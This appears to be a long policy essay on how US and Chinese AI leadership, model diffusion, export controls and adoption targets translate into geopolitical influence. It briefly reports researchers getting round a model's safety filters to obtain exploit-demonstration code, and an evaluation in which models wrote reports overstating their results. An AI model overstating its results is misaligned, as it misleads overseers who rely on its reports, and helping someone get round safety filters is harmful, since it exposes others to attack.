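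American companies have similar positions elsewhere. Google offers Malaysia what it calls a "sovereign cloud", and Microsoft is working with the Malaysian government on a national AI centre. Rwanda has agreed with Anthropic to bring AI into its government and education system, according to 华侨网's *训练速度快且成本低”，非洲开发者集体转向中国AI* (2026), a Chinese summary of an article in Foreign Policy. Only 7 percent of people in Rwanda use AI, so this agreement could matter more for its influence on ministries and schools than for the users it adds now.

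Claude is a closed model, so its supplier can interrupt Rwanda's access more easily than Qwen's supplier can interrupt Uganda's. But a ministry that uses Claude only to draft documents could replace it quickly. Dependence will grow if the government builds its records, procedures and teacher training around Claude.

A "sovereign" cloud may keep data inside a country and under local staff, but the foreign company that supplies it still answers to its home government. Sharma notes that African projects to build sovereign AI rely heavily on American clouds and grants. Kenyan officials seem to want a second supplier more than complete independence. John Tanui, a senior official in the digital ministry, says African countries want to benefit from both American and Chinese technology rather than choose between them.

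### Influence without a threat

A country can also influence users who could stop using its AI at any time, because developers who adapt a base model for translation or farming advice may never examine how it answers political questions. The Ugandan government calls Sunflower "homegrown" in *Uganda launches an Artificial Intelligence (AI) language model*, but when researchers asked Sunflower which model it was, it answered Qwen-3.

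Those researchers, from the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, asked Sunflower political questions in Luganda, three times each. Its answers on Taiwan's history and international politics were balanced. But other answers described China as a democracy with Chinese characteristics, avoided criticism of its human rights record, and firmly denied that Xi Jinping is a dictator. On whether Chinese competition hurts Ugandan businesses, two of its three answers were positive and one mentioned some harm.

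Some of the slant probably came from the Ugandan adaptation rather than from China. Sunflower's explanation for the high pay of Ugandan members of parliament was that they work hard and that high pay attracts talent, whereas answers from Alibaba's own Qwen models readily mention the public controversy. A developer who adapts a model can therefore make its political answers better or worse. The sample is also small, with three answers per question, and nobody has shown that these answers changed any user's opinion.

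allAfrica reports that the political answers led Sunflower's developers to use a Google model rather than one of Alibaba's for another project, while Munga gives only practical reasons for the choice. Both may have played a part. But Sunbird later built a new version on Qwen 3.5, so the slant was evidently not decisive.

Licences give model makers another kind of influence. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement, which lets Moonshot ask for a share of what they earn. This clause gives Moonshot little influence over a ministry that runs K3 on its own computers, because the ministry is not a hosting business. Meta's Llama licence also has a commercial restriction. Google's Gemma 4 and Sunbird's adaptation of it use Apache 2.0, which allows almost any use and which the publisher can't revoke while users keep to its terms.

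China is also seeking influence over the international rules for AI. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) describes a shift in its diplomacy from infrastructure and technical standards towards global norms and institutions. Semafor's *Token diplomacy* reports that a large Chinese delegation promoted free Chinese models at the United Nations' AI for Good summit in 2026, while the heads of the American frontier labs stayed away. Popular models may make such diplomacy easier, but China had successes before its models were the most popular. The UN adopted China's resolution on helping countries build AI skills in July 2024 (Okolo, 2026, *Priorities for U.S. Participation in International AI Capacity-Building*), a year before total downloads of Chinese open models passed those of American ones.

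## What influence does a lead at the frontier give that wide use does not?

A country whose labs have the best model can refuse it to others, who cannot get an equal one elsewhere. The maker of a widely used open-weight model cannot withdraw the copies people already have. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic cut off foreign access to its two newest models, which is the clearest test so far of how much influence this power gives.

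### The order to Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5, the version for general use, came with smaller programs that block requests that look like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations that would use it to find and fix software flaws. About 200 institutions in 15 countries already had an earlier version, Mythos Preview, according to *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026), an Al Jazeera article reprinted by Dominican Republic Post.

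On 12 June, the US government cited national security and ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and the company's own foreign employees (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone but kept its older models running.

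Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department. The government did not publish it. The most likely legal basis, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), is a 2018 law on export controls, which lets the department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department often sends such letters about chips bound for China, but one covering every foreigner was unprecedented. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing of AI models.

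The order was prompted by a report from Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that result. If it is right, though, the order denied foreigners a capability that a Chinese company already offered them.

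The government backed down in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On 30 June it lifted the controls, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company also promised the government early access to future models, staff to work alongside its testers, and computing power for its research.

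### Did the order show leverage or spend it?

The episode shows how much other countries wanted the models, but not what they would have given for access, because the US government asked for nothing in exchange. Britain asked for an exemption and the United States refused, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026), even though Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for "broad and inclusive" access to American models.

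At the G7 summit on 17 June, French president Emmanuel Macron said that France would not buy models that someone could switch off overnight. But the same day he also led talks on getting those models through "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). Austria went further and urged the European Union to explore hosting Anthropic, according to Abdullahi's *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions* (2026). Hosting in Austria would not have helped in June, because the US order applied to foreign nationals wherever they were.

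All these governments could have downloaded a strong Chinese model for free, but they still lobbied for the American one. This is good evidence that governments value something in a frontier model that a free, slightly weaker one does not provide.

The order did little practical damage, however, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and customers could go back to the model they had used the week before. A customer who is cut off loses the difference in value between the best model and the next best one it can still get. Suppose a bank in imaginary Belmark gains $100,000 a month from Fable 5 and would gain $90,000 from an older model that it can start using the same day. Nineteen days without Fable 5 would cost the bank about $6,000. If no other model could do the job, it would lose about $63,000.

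A government's power to hurt others by withholding a model therefore depends on how far that model leads the next-best one and on how many people have built their work around it. In June the lead was real, but people had had almost no time to build around the model. Dependence can grow quickly, though. Haitham Mengad, who runs a music start-up, said losing Fable made him realise "it's almost like a drug", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge*.

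The political damage was easier to see. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said on 14 June that countries "will have done something wrong" if they failed to diversify (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). Two days later the French prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced that the civil service would use a tool based on models from Mistral. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, told Bloomberg it had seen a "huge" amount of new interest. Executives told Politico that the order might also undercut a government programme's sales pitch for American AI abroad (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *China promotes AI sovereignty and open models*).

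Much of this diversification was already under way. The European Union had launched its plan for "tech sovereignty" earlier in June, before the order, and France is unlikely to have prepared a new tool for its whole civil service in four days. Bergen and Nussbaum also report, in *Trump's Anthropic crackdown sets off AI alarms for US allies*, that Lecornu said a French firm would replace the American company Palantir at the domestic intelligence agency. Palantir replied that its contract, renewed in late 2025 for several years, remained fully in effect.

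Usage data don't settle the matter either. Hürriyet Daily News reports the order alongside a fall in the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on the model-switching service OpenRouter, from 55 to 33 percent between January and June. The order came on 12 June, so most of the fall must have happened before it, and price is a likelier cause.

The alternatives were also poor. Mistral's best model in September scored 20 points below Fable 5 on Epoch AI's index, a gap as large as that between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. In Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, calls Chinese open models "an attractive back-up" for some uses. But he says no country is close enough to the United States in data centres or chips to give the Trump administration second thoughts.

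The order showed that the United States has leverage, but it also reduced that leverage. Foreign buyers learned that access to American models can end on a Friday afternoon without a published reason, so they will keep a second supplier ready. With a second supplier, the next cut-off would harm them less, and threatening one would give the United States less influence. How much leverage the United States lost depends on whether governments sign the contracts they discussed in June, which may take years to become clear.

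The government gained the most control over American companies. It received promises from Anthropic and got OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI at first offered only a preview to government-approved partners (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). Such control may be useful to a government that plans to bargain with access later. The columnist Ross Douthat expects it to matter a great deal. He argues in *American AI dominance is going to create new issues for sovereignty* (The Straits Times, 2026) that the battle over Anthropic is the start of a new kind of conflict.

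### Weights that nobody can recall

The Chinese government cannot cut off Qwen or DeepSeek models that people have already downloaded, but it may want that power over future ones.

In July, Reuters reported that officials from China's Ministry of Commerce had spent a month in meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreign access to the most capable Chinese models. The talks covered closed and open-weight models, including some the companies had not yet released, according to The Next Web's *China weighs curbing overseas access to its top AI models*. *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (Nusca, 2026) notes that the proposals also mentioned penalties for leaking or stealing the technology.

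A formal draft followed on 16 October. It would ban exports of 14 more technologies and restrict exports of another 26, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). Officials describe the change as routine and aimed at no particular country, the same article reports. Of the 40 technologies, 23 concern AI. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) reports that these include "top-ranked" foundation models and advanced agents. The draft would also ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict technology for discovering software flaws.

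The draft did not immediately stop open releases. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 weights became public the same month, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed a registration process that lets them release models openly and license them abroad. The account also explained that foreigners could still use any Chinese model through an app, a website or a paid interface. The controls would apply only to transferring the technology itself or installing it on servers abroad.

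If the final rules keep that distinction, a Chinese lab will be able to sell access to its best model to anyone but will need permission to hand over the weights. That would push Chinese labs towards the usual American arrangement, in which the supplier keeps the model and can cut off the customer. Alibaba already sells some of its strongest models, such as Qwen 3.6 Plus, only this way.

Chinese models would lose foreign users if the Chinese government took this power. Chinese firms have warned regulators that tighter controls would limit adoption of their models abroad, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*. They are probably right, because many foreign users chose these models so that they could run them on their own machines or through a host in their own country. A firm in Nairobi or San Francisco that had to send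 its data to a server in Hangzhou might pay more for Claude instead.

The Chinese and American governments therefore face the same trade-off from opposite positions. A country that releases its models more freely gains more users but has less power over them. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, expects China to move towards control as its models improve. If governments consider models at the level of Mythos risky, Mollick told Hürriyet Daily News, "China will also not want them to be open." In that case, free Chinese models would fall further behind the frontier, and download counts would measure the spread of older, weaker models.

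### Chips, the layer beneath

A country that withholds chips affects what a rival can build next year, whereas withholding a model affects people who want to use it now. The United States is much further ahead in computing capacity than in models. Clemens Fuest, president of the German research institute ifo, puts the US share of the world's AI infrastructure at 75 percent, against 15 percent for China and less than 5 percent for Europe.

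For years the American controls had a large gap, because a Chinese lab that could not import the best Nvidia chips could still rent time on them in a data centre in another country. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the rule in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

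A government that controls chip exports can cut off access to rented chips faster than to exported ones, because a provider in a third country can end a rental contract in a day, while a chip already in a Chinese data centre is hard to take back. A lab that rents computing power can therefore lose it quickly, just as a hospital can lose access to a closed model it rents.

Unnamed sources told the Singapore newspaper The Business Times that Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K3, expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). That implies about six months between releases now.

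If each new Moonshot model matches what the American frontier could do five months earlier, as K3 roughly did, Moonshot's lag is five months at each release and grows by a month every month until the next one.

| Moonshot's lag behind the American frontier | A release every 6 months | A release every 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| On the day of a release | 5 months | 5 months |
| Just before the next release | 11 months | 17 months |
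| On average | 8 months | 11 months |

The average lag grows by only three months, even though the interval doubles. The calculation understates Moonshot's lag in one way, because a lab with less computing power would probably also make weaker models. It overstates the lag for China as a whole, because other Chinese labs release models between Moonshot's, although the same rule would slow them too. The forecast also concerns a complete loss of access, while a licensing rule may leave some.

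Chip controls may also be one reason Chinese models spread so widely. Zweifel-Keegan argues that China lacks the computing power to run AI for the whole world from its own data centres, so it publishes weights and leaves users to pay for the machines. If the Chinese government now restricts exports of the best weights, its labs will find it harder to get round the chip shortage this way.

### Tasks for which a few users are enough

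Some military and intelligence work, such as finding flaws in an opponent's software, needs only a small team with a strong enough model. The British and American trial of Kimi K3 also found that the gap between the best American and Chinese models is wider on such tasks than on general tests.

With a lead of a few months, defenders who get the stronger model first can repair their systems before a rival's model is good enough to find the same holes. Whoever controls access decides which countries' banks, hospitals and power companies get that head start. Mythos 5 returned on 26 June only to American organisations, and at the end of the month Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for its foreign partners. An ally waiting for access has a reason to stay on good terms with the United States, while Qwen downloads, however many, do not give China this kind of influence.

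But part of this benefit reaches other countries without anyone's permission. The firms with access to Mythos in early June included Apple, Google and Microsoft. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, it sends the fix to customers abroad as well as in the United States.

Ordinary foreign customers never get frontier capabilities in cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic designed Fable 5 to pass questions in these fields to an older model. A country could therefore have a huge number of foreign users of its frontier models and still reserve the models' most dangerous abilities for a few chosen users at home.

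A country's armed forces may also be unable to use its best model. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk, and by June it was seeking other suppliers. Anthropic's models accounted for part of the American lead on benchmarks, so that lead overstated what the American armed forces could use.

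### Could a small lead become a decisive one?

The most serious case against measuring adoption concerns what a lab can do with its best model internally. If AI speeds up AI research, the leader's model helps build the next one, which helps build the one after that. A lead of a few months could then become overwhelming before the slow spread of AI through offices and factories has made much difference. In that case, Ding's history of electricity and machine tools would be a poor guide, because electric motors did not design better motors.

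The argument needs four things to be true:

1. AI can do most of the work of improving AI, including thinking of new methods.
2. Each improvement makes the next one come at least as quickly, even though the easy discoveries go first.
3. The leader keeps its gains away from rivals and has enough chips to exploit them.
4. The resulting lead lets the leader change what other countries do within a year or two.

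OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) reports the company's pretraining loss over time. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) calculates from these figures that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size, data and computing power, would suggest a slowdown. OpenAI thinks it conceivable that AI will bring an avalanche of pretraining advances as soon as 2027.

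This striking change might be the beginning of a compounding lead, but the faster fall in loss doesn't show what caused it. Human researchers may have had several good ideas in one year. The record also covers only OpenAI, so it can't show whether OpenAI is pulling away from its rivals or they have all sped up together.

The public scores show much less acceleration. On Epoch AI's index, the frontier rose from 156.2 in early February to 162.5 in June, a rate of about 19 points a year, compared with 14 a year since late 2024. After that, no model passed Fable 5 before September. The scores exclude anything the labs kept private and everything they released in the autumn, so they may not yet reflect any further acceleration.

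Epoch AI tested the first premise more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). It gave two models a training problem for which people had recently found a better method that the models had not seen. The models spent thousands of dollars on experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2 percent, and both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, even though they already had information about the human method.

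One problem is a small sample, and models are improving quickly. Still, the result matters because of how speed-ups combine. If AI makes a share p of research s times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, research as a whole speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Suppose AI makes four-fifths of research work ten times faster. Research as a whole then speeds up by a factor of 1 / (0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6. Even if AI did that four-fifths instantly, research would be only five times faster, because people would still do the remaining fifth at the old pace. If inventing new training methods belongs to that remaining fifth, the lead compounds much less than the share of code written by AI would suggest.

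### How well do the replies work?

The first thing sceptics usually point out is that China has stayed only months behind, so the leader has not yet run away. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a steady lag in months can hide a growing gap in ability. A follower that repeats everything the leader did, five months late, stays five months behind for ever. But the gap in ability is

gap = pace of the frontier × lag

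and so it grows whenever the pace does.

| Pace of the frontier, in points a year | Gap that a five-month lag produces |
|---|---|
| 14 (the recent pace) | 6 points |
| 28 (twice as fast) | 12 points |
| 98 (seven times as fast) | 41 points |

The last row uses METR's factor of seven only as an illustration, because nobody knows how a fall in loss converts into points on the index. A gap of 41 points is twice the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. If research accelerates, the lag in months that governments often quote will become a less and less reliable measure of how far ahead the leader is.

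A follower with fewer chips might fall further behind. If it progresses at half the leader's speed, a five-month lag grows after one year to 11 months of the leader's progress. This possibility connects chip controls to the compounding argument, and is probably the best reason to think the rule on remote access matters more than the order to Anthropic.

Copying helps followers catch up. Labs read each other's papers, hire each other's staff and train models on the outputs of rivals' models, all of which takes fewer resources than making the original discoveries. AI could speed up copying as much as it speeds up research. A leader can protect itself by keeping its best models private, since rivals cannot train on the outputs of a model they cannot use. But it then gives up subscription revenue and a way to win goodwill from foreign governments, so it has to decide how much access to sell.

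The need for deployment weakens the case for some kinds of influence more than others. Economic gains from a better model still depend on slow changes in factories and offices, but a lab or an agency can use a new ability in cyber operations or AI research within days. The compounding argument is therefore most convincing for security and least convincing for trade, loans and markets.

Use also helps to pay for the next model. DW puts Anthropic's revenue at nearly $47 billion a year, and a lab without customers could not buy the chips that a compounding lead requires. However, only some kinds of use bring these benefits. Customers' money goes mainly to companies with closed models, which were already at the frontier. When people run their own copies of an open-weight model, its maker gets no record of what they ask.

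China's own factories are a better case for learning from use. *Two Loops* (2026), from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, distinguishes a digital loop, in which labs train frontier models on advanced chips, from a physical loop. In the physical loop, manufacturers use AI in their work, which produces data that improve the models. American export controls do little to interrupt this loop, because open models need less computing power to run. The Chinese government encourages it by letting companies count data as an asset on their balance sheets.

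This second loop depends on domestic adoption, and foreign downloads add almost nothing to it. It could plausibly give China better robots and better-run factories. Assembly-line records seem much less likely to help a lab invent a new training method, and the compounding argument depends on that kind of invention.

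## How do governments define winning?

American and Chinese policy documents each define success in AI in several ways, and progress towards one goal can set back another.

### American goals: the best models and the biggest market

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 begins with two goals: America "must have the most powerful AI systems in the world" and must also lead in applying them (copy in AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). The official summary, *America's AI Action Plan*, explains the second goal by saying that growth, jobs and scientific advances come from using technology.

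The plan identifies "limited and slow adoption", especially in large, established organisations, as the main obstacle to benefiting from AI. It sets no target percentage for adoption by firms, but it calls on agencies to measure progress. Government statisticians are to use the Census Bureau's business survey to study AI's effect on jobs, and a standards agency is to measure how much AI raises productivity at realistic tasks. The Defense Department is to compare how far American, rival and adversary security agencies have adopted AI, even though frontier capability matters most in security work.

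The plan also covers foreign uptake. It says open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in business and research, though it leaves developers to decide whether to publish their weights. It offers American AI exports to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance" (quoted in Axios, 2025). CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, contrasts this with the Biden administration's reliance on restricting chip exports.

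Officials have been more specific about what would count as winning. In Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025), the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan says "the metric is market share" and suggests counting the tokens that models process. David Sacks, then the president's adviser on AI, preferred a share of computing power. According to MeriTalk, he said in June 2025 that if American technology made up 80 percent of global compute in five years, "that means that we won". A month later he said American companies should have 80 percent of the market, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation*.

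These definitions give very different results for 2026.

| Definition of winning | American position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Most powerful systems | First, about four to eight months ahead of China on general tests |
| 80 percent of global compute | Possibly reached already |
| Largest share of tokens | Behind China on OpenRouter, but probably ahead outside China once closed services are included |
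| Leading use at home | 21st by share of working-age people who use AI |

The second row depends on what counts as American. Clemens Fuest estimates that the United States has 75 percent of the world's AI infrastructure and China has 15 percent. If that refers to where the machines are, and most machines in the remaining 10 percent use American chips, then American technology already accounts for more than 80 percent.

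The choice of measure also affects policy. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that selling American chips to China is self-defeating because the chips help Chinese labs improve their models. Krishnan replies that the sales take revenue from Huawei and slow its progress. A sale can therefore raise America's share of the chip market while shrinking its lead in models, so an official who judges by market share will approve it more readily than one who judges by benchmark scores.

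Officials also switch between measures. When Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached the top of a website-coding leaderboard in July 2026, Sacks called it "concerning" and warned that America could lose the race, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). A year earlier he had defined victory by market share, which the leaderboard does not measure. The new warning supported his case for light regulation.

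Brad Smith's distinction between an innovation race and a diffusion race has a similar ambiguity. Munga recounts that Smith told the Senate that the country whose technology is most broadly adopted around the world would win the diffusion race. Smith's definition concerns adoption abroad, whereas Ding's historical theory is about diffusion at home. Smith's company, Microsoft, sells AI and cloud services abroad, so it would gain from a policy that treats exports as the goal.

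### The turn to "super intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Days later he created a Super Intelligence Force to "ensure that America continues to lead the World" in the technology, ABC News reported in *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026).

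The new name is weak evidence that the US government has given up on diffusion, partly because the export programme continued under a new name. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that the order applies the term to everything American law already defines as AI. That definition covers even a program that answers customers' emails, though the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new one for Congress. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people, and Munga presents the new name as a commitment to the frontier. He adds that Trump's talks with China's president, Xi Jinping, in September and November also focused on frontier AI.

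### What the export programme has delivered

Trump created the programme by executive order in July 2025. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), says that leading in frontier AI is not enough and that other countries must also adopt American technology, standards and "governance models". Groups of companies, called consortia, propose packages with five layers:

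1. chips, servers, storage, cloud services and networks
2. systems for preparing and labelling data
3. AI models
4. security measures
5. applications for particular uses, such as healthcare or farming

Federal agencies can support the chosen packages with loans, guarantees, investment, insurance against political risk, and feasibility studies.

A package of this kind would tie a customer to its supplier more firmly than a model alone would, because cloud services are much harder to replace. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) objects that the plan treats the rest of the world as a market and draws partners into dependent technological ecosystems. Washington may see that dependence as an advantage, but the order to Anthropic in June 2026 has since given buyers a concrete reason to worry about it.

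The International Trade Administration accepted proposals from April to June. Its *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) reports that companies submitted 78 applications. On 16 November the Commerce Department named the first 33 consortia, according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026). Nineteen companies, including Microsoft and IBM, lead them, according to the Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026).

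Nearly 16 months after the order, the programme had produced a list of approved sellers. American diplomats will offer the packages to foreign buyers from what Stan calls a "menu", and the sellers will get faster export-licence reviews and priority for federal finance. The number of consortia shows that American companies want this help, but it does not measure foreign demand.

Even completed sales will be hard to interpret. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warn against using the programme to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. If the programme reports $10 billion in sales, but companies would have made $8 billion of those without help, it has added only $2 billion. Salesforce, a business-software company that leads one consortium, says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries, so some of its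 future foreign sales would probably have happened without the programme. A second phase, which opened to applications on 30 November, lets companies seek support for single deals without offering all five layers. This could help smaller firms, but it also makes existing deals easier to bring into the programme.

The United States has also made agreements with individual governments. On 23 November it agreed to allow exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), which does not mention the export programme. Up to 100,000 are for Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centres that American companies operate in Qatar. Every chip would raise the American share of global compute, but the deal does not guarantee that Qataris will use AI more,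 because data centres can serve customers anywhere.

A week earlier, the Commerce Department had made advanced chips harder to buy in five other countries: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The chips now require a licence there because buyers might pass them on, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if they meet reporting requirements, so a local cloud company in Jakarta faces an obstacle that an American competitor there can avoid. The rule may increase American companies' share of these markets while giving the five governments another reason to look for a Chinese supplier.

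### Chinese goals: a percentage at home and members abroad

China has set numerical targets for adoption. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its plan for "AI Plus", a policy of bringing AI into science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The plan calls for new-generation smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to reach a "penetration rate" above 70 percent by 2027 and above 90 percent by 2030.

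The plan does not specify what its percentages measure. Suppose that 70 percent of people in a Chinese city own a phone with a built-in AI assistant, 35 percent use the assistant every week, and 5 percent have jobs that AI has substantially changed. An official could report any of these figures as the penetration rate. If the target meant the share of all Chinese people who use generative AI, the official count of 515 million users in June 2025 would put the starting point at about 37 percent, and China would have to almost double that share in two and a half years. If the target meant the share of new phones with AI features, manufacturers could probably meet it without anyone changing how they work.

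The Chinese government also wants to lead in invention. Its 2017 AI plan set the goal of becoming the world's "primary AI innovation centre" by 2030, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). The two governments therefore differ more clearly in their numerical targets than in whether they pursue diffusion or the frontier. China has set a percentage and a date for adoption at home, while American officials have named a percentage only for market share.

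AI Plus also supports open source. It promises help for communities that share models, tools and data, and encourages universities to count open-source contributions towards students' credits and in staff assessments. The talks on limiting foreign access to the best Chinese models run counter to this policy.

China is also seeking a role in writing the rules for AI abroad. In July 2026 Xi announced the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. Chatham House classes all 29 founding members as Global South countries, including Indonesia, Brazil, Malaysia, South Africa, Pakistan and Russia. Xi promised to help such countries build skills and close the digital divide, and called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI under human control. Chatham House observes that in China, human control effectively means control by Communist Party bodies.

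China has also outlined plans for about 5,000 training places, through cooperation centres linked to groups such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. If only WAICO's founders shared them, each would get about 170. That is far fewer than the 300,000 people Huawei has promised to train in Pakistan, though a course for senior regulators could matter more than its size suggests.

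Chatham House argues that China's bid to set rules would attract little support without its impressive models. Popular models probably help, but WAICO's 29 members are weak evidence of influence, because joining an organisation is easy. Better evidence would be a member that changed its laws or its vote because of WAICO. Three of the founders, Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil, are also among the five countries in the new American chip rule. The rule's stated reason is the risk of diversion, and it does not mention their membership, but China and the United States are now both putting effort into the same countries.

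Rapid adoption also carries a political risk at home. Chatham House estimates that about 320 million people in China work in the gig economy, without normal labour protection or welfare. If AI takes many people's jobs, local officials may have to choose between meeting their adoption targets and protecting employment.

### What can a country without a frontier lab aim for?

If countries are ranked by their best model, most can only accept a low place or spend heavily trying to catch up. They can win on domestic adoption, as the United Arab Emirates has shown. When the measure is foreign uptake, most countries are mainly customers, but they can bargain over prices, training and data centres when two suppliers are competing for their business.

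Singapore has chosen a target that largely fits Ding's theory. Its 2023 national strategy sets a goal of 15,000 AI practitioners, roughly triple the number at the time. These practitioners can adapt AI for banks, hospitals and ministries, whoever made the underlying model. They also make it easier to change suppliers, which matters because Singapore uses both American and Chinese models.

India has put more emphasis on computing power. In 2024 the government approved the IndiaAI Mission, with a budget of about $1.25 billion, partly to give start-ups and researchers cheap access to at least 10,000 advanced chips. By May 2025 it had arranged access to more than 34,000. This supports Indian developers who want to build models for the country's many languages. But the number of chips doesn't show whether anyone has built something useful with them. The total is also modest next to the 300,000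 chips that the United States may allow into Qatar, which has about three million people.

The European Union's target is for at least 75 percent of its businesses to use cloud computing, big data or AI by 2030. The legal text counts a business that uses any one of the three, so a shop that stores its accounts online but doesn't use AI would qualify. In 2023, 45 percent of EU businesses bought cloud services and only 8 percent used AI. The European Commission also compares AI use alone with the 75 percent target, which is a much harder test. By that measure, the EU was still far from the target in 2025, when 20 percent of businesses used AI.

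### When a measure becomes a target

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. The share of firms that use AI, for example, is informative while firms adopt AI only because they find it useful. Once officials' careers depend on that share, they have a reason to raise it in the easiest way.

Suppose a country tells each province to get 70 percent of its firms to use AI. One province has 10,000 firms, of which 2,000 already do, so it needs 5,000 more. Rebuilding a firm's work around AI costs $100,000, while a chatbot subscription costs $200 a year. The governor can meet the target by rebuilding work at those firms for $500 million or by buying them subscriptions for $1 million a year, and the official statistics will look the same.

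In 2016 China's finance ministry found that five bus makers had wrongly claimed about 1 billion yuan in electric vehicle subsidies, some of it for vehicles they had not finished. China still became the largest market for electric cars, so inflated figures and real diffusion can exist together. A subsidy for AI could work the same way, with some firms taking the money and ignoring the software while others discover that they need it.

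Benchmarks have the same weakness, and companies have exploited it even without a government target to meet. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation in LMArena's blind vote, and it ranked second. The released version later ranked 32nd. LMArena changed its rules and said Meta had not followed LMArena's policy as intended.

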